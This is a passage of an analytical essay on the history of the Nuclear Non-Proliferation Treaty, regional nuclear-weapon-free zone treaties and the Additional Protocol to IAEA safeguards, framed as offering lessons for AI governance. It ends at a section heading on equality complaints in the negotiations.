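# Backlash against unequal nuclear rules, from the Additional Protocol dispute to the nuclear ban treaty, and what it suggests for AI

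## The nuclear bargain and its review conferences

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 191 member states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty allows five members, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to all the others. Many of those other states objected before the treaty took effect, and their objections have since shaped nuclear inspections, a set of regional treaties, half a century of diplomatic conferences and, in 2017, a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. This history is also relevant to artificial intelligence,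 where a few powerful states lead and the rest may end up living under rules they had little part in writing.

### Two classes of state

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, qualified by a little over two years. Any state that first tested after the cutoff can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever weapons it has. After India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998, the NPT's members said in 2000 that the tests gave the two countries no special status.

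The treaty text, which the UN's disarmament office publishes as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles. Six of them carry most of the bargain:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
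- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and all parties export nuclear material to such states only under inspection.
- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy, provided they respect Articles I and II, and those able to help others develop it should do so.
- Article VI: every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional arms as well.
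- Article X: a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same article called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last.

These duties are not equally firm. A state that joins under Article II must give up nuclear weapons immediately, and inspectors can check that it complies. Article VI has no deadline, and it commits states only to negotiate in good faith, not to reach an agreement or dismantle any weapons.

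The looseness came from the negotiations. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), India and Mexico led an attempt to include a clear list of disarmament priorities, starting with a ban on nuclear tests. They got the test ban into the preamble. The non-aligned negotiators also wanted a binding promise that the nuclear-weapon states would not attack them with nuclear weapons (a "negative security assurance"). The United States could not accept one, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, against the Soviet Union's non-nuclear allies. The final text had no such promise, which was one of India's reasons for refusing to sign.

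The provisions that later gave the non-aligned states most of their leverage came from American allies. West Germany and Italy doubted that American protection would last forever and wanted a chance to leave the treaty at fixed intervals. They settled for a review conference after five years, the option of more every five years after that, and a decision after twenty-five years on how long the treaty would last.

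### Who has to accept inspectors

Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whereas older agreements covered particular plants or imports. The state declares its initial stock of material, then reports changes as material moves, plants operate and new plants open. Inspectors check these reports. The IAEA's governing board approved a model for these agreements in April 1971.

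IAEA inspections concentrated on declared material in known plants, so most of the effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries and, by the 1980s, seemed unlikely to build a bomb in secret. Inspectors did not detect Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991, and the IAEA responded with a voluntary supplement, the Additional Protocol.

Nuclear-weapon states do not need a comprehensive agreement. Inspections verify that states keep their promise not to divert civil material into weapons, and states that are allowed to have weapons have made no such promise. Because inspections also cost money and disrupt reactor operations, the industrial non-nuclear-weapon states feared that competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would gain a commercial advantage by avoiding them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union responded by volunteering parts of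 their civil industries for inspection, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes as an exercise in "equality of misery". This eased the commercial complaint but did not change the legal difference between the two groups of states.

### The non-aligned states and the consensus custom

Most of the pressure on the nuclear-weapon states has come from the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states that takes common positions at UN and NPT meetings. One member speaks for the rest, as Indonesia did at a 2024 preparatory session, according to a United Nations record. From 1975 the NAM was one of three caucuses at review conferences, alongside Western and Eastern groups. Its members valued these meetings because the NPT was the only treaty in which the nuclear-weapon states had accepted a legal duty to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. They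 judged whether those states were keeping their word by progress towards a test ban.

Self-interest as well as principle held the group together. Arab members wanted pressure on Israel and African members wanted pressure on apartheid South Africa, so each had reason to back the other. Neither had much reason to bring up the nuclear ambitions of India, Pakistan, Argentina or Brazil.

A smaller group, the New Agenda Coalition, formed in 1998. Its members are Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, and it cut across the old caucuses, since Ireland and New Zealand sit with the West. The six governments wanted specific disarmament steps and could bargain much faster than 120 that first had to agree among themselves, which mattered a good deal in 2000.

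The treaty does not require a review conference to agree on anything. Still, every conference has tried to produce a final document or declaration by consensus, which means that no party objects (Hartwell and Spilman, *The False Binary*, a study for the British think tank BASIC, 2026). The rules also allow a vote. Under the draft rules for 2026, delegates must first exhaust every effort at consensus, and the president then defers the vote for 48 hours. After that, a text passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and those supporters include a majority of the states taking part (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

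By custom, the parties do not apply that rule to final documents, probably because a disarmament plan needs the cooperation of the few states that have nuclear weapons, and a text passed over their objections would not get it. The nuclear-weapon states do not regard even the consensus documents as legally binding.

The drawback of consensus is that one delegation can block what the other 190 accept, even on the last afternoon. Russia did this in 2022 over wording about a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, after other important delegations had reluctantly decided to accept a draft that disappointed them. A state can even use its objection to protect itself. In 2000 the last obstacle to agreement was a passage on Iraq's failure to comply with the treaty, and Iraq, as a party taking part in the conference, had to approve the wording. Because Iraq's objection counts as much as that of the United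 States, the review conference is in this respect the most equal part of an unequal system.

### What the parties promised in 1995 and 2000

The decision on the treaty's duration fell due in 1995 and needed only a majority of the parties. The United States, the European Union and their partners lobbied hard to extend it indefinitely. Others urged the NAM states to hold out for limited periods, so that the nuclear-weapon states would have to come back for each renewal and show what they had done about disarmament. A majority came round to indefinite extension, but the conference surrounded it with other commitments. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) reproduces all four texts of the package:

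- The extension decision made the treaty permanent.
- A decision on principles and objectives set disarmament goals: a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate talks on ending production of the fissile material used in weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal.
- A decision on the review process kept the five-yearly conferences, added longer preparatory meetings and told the parties to plan ahead as well as look back.
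- A resolution on the Middle East called on every state in the region to join the NPT, and for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The Arab states demanded the resolution in return for accepting indefinite extension. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the other parties did nothing about Israel's nuclear capabilities. They made this demand late in the conference, and the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to sponsor the resolution. The parties then adopted the whole package without a vote. Some negotiators from non-nuclear states called the bargain "permanence with accountability".

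The accountability half went badly. Negotiators finished the test ban on time in 1996, but the US Senate refused to ratify it and it has never come into force. The talks on fissile material did not begin.

At the 2000 conference the New Agenda Coalition tried for something more specific. Its members negotiated privately with the five nuclear-weapon states, at first outside the UN building, until a television crew came across them by accident and the talks moved indoors. China held out longest, over a paragraph on transparency. The result was a list of thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. It included:

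- bringing the test ban into force, with a moratorium on testing until then;
- a treaty on fissile material within five years;
- further American and Russian reductions;
- openness about arsenals, fewer short-range weapons, lower alert levels and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in defence policy;
- regular reports by every party on what it had done to carry out Article VI.

In the sixth step, which mattered most to the coalition, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to get rid of all their nuclear weapons. It committed them to a result rather than just to negotiations, as Article VI had, but like Article VI it set no date.

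Many non-nuclear-weapon states treat both packages as obligations owed to them. This is easy to understand for 1995, when they permanently gave up a recurring chance to withhold renewal in return for promises about future behaviour. The 2000 final document records this exchange in wording that the nuclear-weapon states accepted, describing the Middle East resolution as part of "the basis on which" the parties extended the treaty without a vote.

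On the other side, the promises of 1995 and 2000 are political commitments, without the legal force of the treaty. Step eleven of the thirteen reaffirms general and complete disarmament as the ultimate objective, and some governments concluded that step six was also conditional on progress towards that objective. Permanence also had benefits for the non-nuclear-weapon states. It won support in 1995 partly because of a sense that they had more to gain in security from the treaty than the nuclear-weapon states did, since it keeps their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons.

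The claim seems stronger for 1995, when the non-nuclear states made an identifiable concession, than for 2000, when they gave up little beyond the option of refusing a final document. The thirteen steps agreed in 2000 look more like a schedule for meeting the existing disarmament commitment than a promise made in return for a new concession.

### Eleven conferences

The parties have met to review the treaty eleven times. Hartwell and Spilman's study covers the outcomes up to 2022, and *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, gives the number of parties at each meeting. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes how the latest meeting ended.

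| Year | Parties | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 91 | Consensus declaration | Strong leadership by the Swedish president |
| 1980 | 109 | No agreement | Disarmament, amid tension over Afghanistan |
| 1985 | 131 | Consensus declaration | Divisive issues went into a separate text |
| 1990 | 140 | No agreement | The test ban |
| 1995 | 178 | No final declaration, but the extension package | The extension left little time for the review |
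| 2000 | 187 | Consensus document with the thirteen steps | Talks between the New Agenda Coalition and the five |
| 2005 | 188 | No agreement | Disputes over the 2000 steps, procedure and the Middle East |
| 2010 | 189 | Consensus action plan; the president's review recorded disagreements | Warmer US-Russian relations and the split format |
| 2015 | 190 | No agreement | The Middle East zone and a widely disliked draft |
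| 2022 | 191 | No agreement | Russia's objection over the Ukrainian power plant |
| 2026 | 191 | No agreement | A US-Iranian clash over wording on Iran, among other disputes |

Disputes over disarmament caused review conferences to fail even during the Cold War, starting with the second conference in 1980. That year, many non-nuclear-weapon states thought the nuclear-weapon states had not met their disarmament obligations under Article VI, and they wanted the conference's declaration to press for faster progress. In 1990 they asked for a clear commitment to negotiate a test ban. A compromise had wide support until the United States insisted on adding a phrase about "step-by-step negotiations", which the NAM group, led by Mexico, rejected.

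The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed, the first time three in a row had done so. This is a real change, though the standard for success has also risen. In 1975 a short declaration was enough. Since 1995 the parties have expected a document that reviews the past five years and sets out a plan for the next five, which gives every delegation more to object to. A failed conference doesn't change any legal duty under the treaty, but it may make governments less willing to keep investing in the treaty. Elbahtimy thinks this damage is now serious.

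### What a dissatisfied state can do

The treaty is nearly impossible to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board, so any one of the five can block it. A state that resents the bargain has four other options.

A state remains bound by its existing obligations, but it can refuse new ones. The review section of the 2010 final document describes joining the Additional Protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State". Refusing takes little effort and no allies, and it gives the state something to trade later.

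A non-nuclear-weapon state can block agreement at a review conference. Blocking draws attention and blame, so delegations prefer not to do it alone. It denies the nuclear-weapon states an endorsement but does not reduce their arsenals.

A state can make separate rules with others that share its view. Article VII protects the right of any group of states to ban nuclear weapons from their own territories by regional treaty, and the states behind the 2017 ban treaty applied the idea worldwide. States can make such rules without the nuclear-weapon states' permission, but the rules do not bind any nuclear-weapon state that stays out.

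A state can also withdraw from the treaty under Article X. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in January 2003, and the list of parties still includes it with a footnote. If a state's neighbours followed it out, they too would be free of the treaty's limits, and most governments that dislike the treaty's inequality would presumably dislike that outcome more.

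## 1967 to 2009: regional treaties that exclude nuclear weapons

Latin American governments set separate nuclear rules for their region in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. It opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT, so it cannot have been a reaction to the finished NPT and its division of states into two classes. The governments mainly wanted to keep other countries' nuclear weapons out. Four more regions later wrote treaties that, like Tlatelolco, established nuclear-weapon-free zones.

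Within a zone, every member accepts the same ban. The members then ask the nuclear-weapon states to sign separate protocols containing a negative security assurance, the legally binding promise that the non-aligned states failed to get into the NPT. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) reproduces the texts and lists the parties as of 12 March 2026:

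| Treaty | Region | Opened for signature | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 1969 | 33 |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 1986 | 14 |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 1997 | 10 |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 2009 | 43 |
| Central Asian (Semipalatinsk) | Central Asia | 2006 | 2009 | 5 |

*The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) counts eleven parties to the Bangkok Treaty. The eleventh is presumably Timor-Leste, which in October 2025 joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional body behind the treaty.

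### Missiles in Cuba and a treaty in Mexico

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to nuclear war. The rest of Latin America had no say in the crisis. Brazil proposed a nuclear-free Latin America at the United Nations that autumn. In April 1963 the presidents of Mexico, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador announced that they wanted a treaty, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea in November. Brazil became more cautious after its army took power in 1964, and Mexico led the effort from then on. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles chaired the negotiations in Mexico City and later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament.

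Article 1 of the treaty reflects the Cuban missile crisis. It forbids members to make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, and bans the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession" of them on a member's territory, whoever owns them. The NPT has no such ban on hosting, so a government can station weapons in an allied country as long as it keeps control of them, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba. Several governments still host weapons in this way. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project of Norwegian People's Aid, judges that six non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT acted in 2025 in ways that a ban on hosting foreign nuclear weapons would prohibit: Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye.

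The Latin American governments accepted inspection. Article 13 of the treaty requires every member to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The treaty also set up a regional agency, OPANAL, based in Mexico City. Any member can ask OPANAL to seek an explanation of a suspicious event in another member state, and OPANAL's council can ask the IAEA for a special inspection.

### A treaty that each state could switch on

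The negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should start. Brazil wanted it to bind nobody until everyone relevant had joined, while Mexico wanted it to start at once among the willing. Article 29 accommodates both. By default the treaty takes effect only when four conditions are met:

- every state in the region has ratified it;
- every outside state with territories in the region has ratified Protocol I, which applies the ban to those territories;
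- every power that has nuclear weapons has ratified Protocol II, which contains the promise not to attack;
- the members have concluded their safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

However, any state can waive some or all of these conditions, and the treaty then binds that state whether or not it binds the others. Mexico ratified the treaty and waived the conditions in September 1967. Barbados became the eleventh state to do so on 25 April 1969. Eleven states were needed to set up OPANAL, and that date is usually given for the treaty's entry into force.

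Brazil was the second state to ratify, in January 1968, but it did not waive the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it for the next 26 years. Chile also ratified without a waiver, in 1974. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify. During this period Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, in plants that the IAEA did not inspect. Both also rejected the NPT as discriminatory. They valued Article 18 of Tlatelolco, which allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, even with devices similar to weapons. Most other governments thought the treaty's definition of a nuclear weapon ruled out such explosions in practice, because a device used for excavation could also be used as a weapon.

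Argentina and Brazil changed course after civilians replaced their military rulers in the 1980s. They opened nuclear sites to each other, gave up peaceful nuclear explosions in 1990 and created a joint inspection agency in 1991. In 1992 the members of Tlatelolco amended the treaty so that the IAEA alone would carry out special inspections, and restricted what OPANAL could pass on about a member's nuclear activities. After these changes, Argentina and Chile accepted the treaty in full on 18 January 1994, and Brazil followed on 30 May. Cuba was the last to join, in October 2002.

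The waiver had a drawback, since Brazil could point to its ratification while keeping its options open. Having no waivers would probably have been worse, because the treaty would have bound nobody until at least 2002, and Cuba, or any other single state, could have delayed it for the whole region.

### What each later treaty added

The South Pacific treaty was a response to nuclear testing in the region by the United States and Britain in the early Cold War, and by France, which was still testing in French Polynesia when the treaty's members met at Rarotonga in 1985. The members closed the loophole in the Latin American treaty by banning any nuclear explosive device "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used". They also banned dumping radioactive waste at sea, required the comprehensive inspections that the NPT had introduced after Tlatelolco, and wrote a third protocol in which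 the nuclear-weapon states promise not to test in the region. France signed that protocol in March 1996, two months after its last test.

The Rarotonga treaty also lets each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons may visit. This allowed Australia to join without giving up its alliance with the United States. Australia is still an umbrella state, relying on American nuclear weapons for its defence, but it cannot allow them to be permanently stationed on its territory. The later treaties also let each member decide on visits.

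ASEAN's members had wanted since the 1970s to insulate Southeast Asia from rivalry between the major powers. In 1995 they signed the Bangkok Treaty, whose nuclear-weapon-free zone extends beyond national territory to continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the belts of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. A member that doubts another's compliance can request a fact-finding mission of three IAEA inspectors. Samuel and colleagues report that suspicions about Myanmar's interest in nuclear weapons tested the treaty around 2010.

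African governments declared in 1964 that they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty, partly because France had tested its first bombs in the Algerian Sahara. They could not conclude one while South Africa's apartheid government was secretly building nuclear weapons. The treaty they signed in 1996 is named after South Africa's nuclear research centre at Pelindaba. Because of South Africa's weapons programme, it includes a clause that no earlier zone needed. Article 6 requires members to declare any capacity to make nuclear explosives, destroy any devices they have built, destroy or convert the factories, and let the IAEA verify all of it. The treaty also bans research on nuclear explosives and armed attacks on nuclear plants within the zone.

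The five Central Asian states signed their treaty at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons for forty years. They promised to help clean up contaminated land. They also went further on inspection than any other region. Article 8 goes beyond the NPT by requiring each member to bring an Additional Protocol into force within 18 months, and not to supply nuclear material or equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state that lacks one.

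The Central Asian treaty's requirement that members adopt an Additional Protocol doesn't fit a simple account of backlash, because many developing states were resisting that obligation at the time. States without nuclear weapons do not necessarily write weaker rules when they write their own. This example is limited evidence, though, because it involves five states, and Uzbekistan already had an Additional Protocol in force when it signed. The 33 members of Tlatelolco and the 43 members of Pelindaba have not added a similar requirement to their own treaties.

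### Promises from the nuclear-weapon states

The zones have ten protocols in total. Some apply the ban to territories inside a zone that belong to a state outside it, such as French Polynesia. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records the following position in March 2026. The qualifications come partly from declarations governments made when they signed or ratified.

| Protocol | Promise | Ratified | Not ratified | Main qualification or dispute |
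|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco I | Apply the ban to outside territories | United States, Britain, France, Netherlands | None | France stressed its right of self-defence |
| Tlatelolco II | No nuclear attack or threat | All five nuclear-weapon states | None | Declarations by all except China |
| Rarotonga I | Apply the ban to outside territories | Britain, France | United States (signed 1996) | None that affects the basic ban |
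| Rarotonga II | No nuclear attack or threat | China, Russia, Britain, France | United States (signed 1996) | Transit, self-defence and breaches by members |
| Rarotonga III | No nuclear tests in the zone | China, Russia, Britain, France | United States (signed 1996) | None that affects the basic ban |
| Bangkok | No attack on members, and no use within the zone | None | All five (none has signed) | Size of the sea area |
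| Pelindaba I | No nuclear attack or threat | China, Russia, Britain, France | United States (signed 1996) | Whether the zone includes Diego Garcia |
| Pelindaba II | No nuclear tests in the zone | China, Russia, Britain, France | United States (signed 1996) | Whether the zone includes Diego Garcia |
| Pelindaba III | Apply the ban to outside territories | France | Spain (has not signed) | Spain's absence |
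| Central Asian | No nuclear attack or threat | China, Russia, Britain, France | United States (signed 2014) | An earlier security treaty with Russia |

Tlatelolco is the only zone whose members have a ratified promise from all five nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against them. The United States signed Protocol II in April 1968, while it was refusing to put the same kind of promise into the NPT, and ratified it in 1971. Latin America had no place in NATO's plans for using nuclear weapons first, so a regional promise constrained Washington much less than a global one. Probably the best argument for working region by region is that a nuclear-weapon state can make a promise in some places even if it thinks it can't in others.

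The promises have exceptions. When the United States ratified Tlatelolco's Protocol II, it declared that a member which attacked someone with the help of a nuclear-weapon state would be violating its own obligations, implying that the member could no longer rely on the American promise. Britain and the Soviet Union reserved the right to reconsider their commitments in similar circumstances, and France stated that nothing in the protocol limited its right of self-defence. In February 2026 OPANAL's members again asked four states to revise or withdraw their declarations, which the members regard as contrary to the treaty.

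They have a point, because an assurance matters most in a war, which is when these declarations give the nuclear-weapon states room to reinterpret it. The protocols for the four later zones also let a party withdraw, on three or twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Still, a government that attacked a zone member with nuclear weapons would have to reconcile the attack with a specific legal commitment, which the NPT does not provide.

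The African treaty, Pelindaba, involves a territorial dispute. Its map includes the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, where Britain and the United States have a military base on the island of Diego Garcia. Britain signed on the understanding that the treaty did not apply there. According to Samuel and colleagues, the commission that oversees the treaty still has no established way to raise such a dispute with an outside power.

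Western governments objected to the Central Asian zone because some of its members already had a security treaty with Russia. Article 12 of the zone's treaty leaves earlier agreements intact, and these governments feared that the Tashkent Collective Security Treaty of 1992 would allow Russia to move nuclear weapons through the region or even deploy them there. In 2006 a UN committee approved a resolution welcoming the zone by 128 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). The United States, Britain and France voted against it. All five nuclear-weapon states nevertheless signed the zone's protocol on 6 May 2014, and all but the United States ratified it within sixteen months. The zone covers only the land, inland waters and airspace of five landlocked countries, so it did not interfere with naval operations.

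### Why no one has signed the Bangkok protocol

The Bangkok protocol does interfere with navies. Tlatelolco's planned zone also reaches far into the oceans, but its promise of non-use protects only the member states. The Bangkok protocol adds a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere "within" the zone. Read literally, this would bar a submarine in the exclusive economic zone of Vietnam or the Philippines from launching a nuclear missile at a target thousands of kilometres away. It would also bar a nuclear attack on an enemy warship in the same waters. The edges of the zone are also in dispute, because parts of these waters lie in the South China Sea, where China and several ASEAN members have competing claims.

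The treaty preserves freedom of navigation, but this has not satisfied the five nuclear-weapon states. They have offered to sign with reservations, which the ASEAN governments have refused to accept. Some of the people Samuel and colleagues consulted also blamed ASEAN's procedure. They thought ASEAN had not consulted the five states closely enough before 1995 and had since left the talks to a chair that changes every year.

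In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister announced that China and Russia had agreed to sign the treaty and that the United States was reviewing it, according to The Star's *China, Russia to sign SEANWFZ treaty, US reviewing* (2025). China has reportedly promised to sign without reservations. Neither China nor Russia had signed by March 2026, and on 20 July 2026 the treaty's commission was still reviewing progress in discussions about signature, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026).

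The contrast with Central Asia suggests that zone states face a trade-off between how much a protocol demands and how many nuclear-weapon states accept it. ASEAN drew up the more ambitious protocol and has no binding assurance after three decades, while the Central Asian governments asked for less and got ratifications from four of the five nuclear-weapon states. China's reported offer would be an exception, but its motive may be that the rule would constrain American submarines near its coast more than its own forces at home.

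### Mongolia on its own

Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China and hosted Soviet bases during the Cold War, declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992. It explored a link with the planned Central Asian zone but found no workable one, so it passed its own law in February 2000. The law bans the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons on Mongolian territory, which makes it stricter on transit than most of the regional treaties.

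The nuclear-weapon states were sympathetic but did not want to set a precedent for other single states. In a joint declaration of September 2012, they promised to respect Mongolia's status but called the declaration "a political commitment only". Mongolia has legally binding commitments from Russia and China through separate bilateral treaties, but not the five-power protocol it wanted. A state can ban nuclear weapons by law without its neighbours, but it then has less leverage to get commitments from the great powers in return.

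### Did the zones restrain anyone?

One objection is that the zones exist where they were least needed. Most of their 105 members never tried to build a bomb, and no zone covers Europe, the Middle East, South Asia or Northeast Asia, where the danger is greater. Egypt hosted the signing of the Treaty of Pelindaba but has never ratified it, in line with its demand that Israel accept a zone in the Middle East too.

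Four members provide a harder test, because they had nuclear weapons or had kept the option open. In each case the decision to stop came before full membership:

- Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to each other by 1991 and accepted Tlatelolco in 1994.
- South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It ratified Pelindaba in 1998.
- Kazakhstan inherited more than a thousand Soviet warheads, sent the last of them to Russia by 1995 and signed the Central Asian treaty in 2006.

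Libya is perhaps the strongest evidence against the zones. It signed the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996 but continued a secret nuclear weapons programme until December 2003, and ratified the treaty in 2005. Failure to ratify is not a reliable sign that a government wants nuclear weapons. The ten African signatories that have yet to ratify include the Central African Republic, Sierra Leone and São Tomé and Príncipe, which have never had a nuclear weapons programme and have more likely delayed because of other priorities.

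The sceptic seems to be right that the zones did not cause these four reversals. Changes of government, the end of the Cold War and US pressure explain more. But the treaties gave governments a way to make a reversal harder to undo. A later South African government that wanted the bomb back would have to break or leave the continental Treaty of Pelindaba as well as the NPT. Leaving Pelindaba requires a year's notice, rather than the NPT's three months. Samuel and colleagues put more weight on habits of consultation, and argue that Tlatelolco removed nuclear weapons from regional rivalry altogether. Their evidence comes largely from consultations with officials and experts who are connected to the zones and have reason to value them.

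Argentina and Brazil had both denounced the NPT for dividing states into two classes. Both accepted Tlatelolco, which sets the same obligations for all its members, before they joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Equal terms apparently made Tlatelolco easier to accept, but it had offered those terms since 1967, and both countries stayed out for a quarter of a century while they wanted to keep the option of a nuclear weapon. Equality seems to have affected which treaty they joined first once they had decided to give up that option, and had much less effect on whether they gave it up.

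The objection is weaker for stationing than for acquisition. A government that doesn't want to build a bomb may still come under pressure to host an ally's, as Cuba did in 1962. The zones legally prohibit this in places where foreign nuclear weapons or nuclear-capable forces were once based, including Central Asia. They have also given some governments a reason to go further. When Kyrgyzstan signed the global ban treaty in September 2025, its foreign minister called this a continuation of the choice it had made with its neighbours at Semipalatinsk, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

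## 1991 to 1997: what the Additional Protocol added to inspections

The Additional Protocol, which the Central Asian governments made compulsory for themselves, exists because Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA for years while inspectors regularly visited the country. Iraq belonged to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers there than any safeguards agreement provides, and inspectors found the programme.

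### What Iraq hid

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in detail. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, the IAEA inspected two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and enriching uranium. Inspectors had never entered those buildings because Iraq had not declared them. Iraq also had larger plants, some unfinished, for enriching uranium and building weapons at undeclared sites around the country.

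Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material, but a surprising amount of the programme fell outside the agreement:

- A state had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq could build large plants without telling anyone.
- Uranium ore concentrate was too impure to come under normal inspection. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of its own and fed it to a secret processing plant.
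- Workshops that made enrichment equipment held no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report them.
- Foreign companies sold Iraq centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, and their governments did not have to inform the IAEA.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement already legally covered material that a state had not declared. But *States’ Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that inspectors could in practice monitor only what the government had declared. Even inside a declared plant, their routine access was limited to agreed measuring points. They could check that a declaration was correct, meaning that all the listed material was there, but had little means of checking that it was complete.

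### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The IAEA did have one stronger tool, the special inspection, which it could request at other locations if it thought its normal information was inadequate. North Korea tested this power soon after its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992.

North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from the plant pointed to several. The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared buildings that appeared to store radioactive waste. That waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused to let inspectors in.

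Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. When North Korea refused, the governing board demanded that it comply within three months. The board had never made such a demand before, and the only previous special inspection had been in Romania, at its government's request. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which also failed to secure the inspection. North Korea later agreed with the United States to freeze its plants under IAEA supervision.

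The IAEA didn't know where to look in Iraq, whereas in North Korea it knew but could not get in. A better inspection agreement can help much more with the first problem than the second. The North Korean case also showed that inspectors could sometimes detect a false declaration without new powers, although it helped that the suspect buildings were close to declared plants. Rosenthal and colleagues note that special inspections came to seem confrontational and to require a compelling case. The IAEA had no routine way to ask about a suspicious building without accusing the government of cheating.

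### "93+2" and the need for a separate agreement

In late 1993 the IAEA's staff began a programme to work out stronger inspection measures. They planned to have proposals ready in two years, which gave the programme its name, "93+2". They ran trials, estimated costs and examined whether existing agreements already permitted each measure. In 1995 they sorted the measures into two groups:

- **Part 1, allowed under existing agreements:** environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access, unannounced inspections of declared plants, remote monitoring, and wider use of public information.
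- **Part 2, requiring new legal authority:** information about factories and research that involve no nuclear material, and access to locations beyond those covered by ordinary inspections.

The IAEA began Part 1 without a new treaty. By the end of June 1997, it had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in 26 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

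Part 2 was harder because a safeguards agreement is a contract between the IAEA and a particular state or group of states. The existing contracts covered all nuclear material, so the board could have interpreted them broadly. The IAEA's staff advised against claiming powers that the texts did not clearly imply, because the agency could not reinterpret a contract on its own. They also thought voluntary permission was too fragile, since a government could withdraw it. The remaining option was a new agreement with each state. France, speaking for the European Union, said that going beyond existing agreements would require an explicit and voluntary commitment from the states concerned.

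States are therefore free to refuse the protocol more because of how existing agreements worked than because of a special concession to critics. Once a state's protocol is in force, however, it is legally binding (IAEA, 2023).

### Complaints about equality in the negotiations

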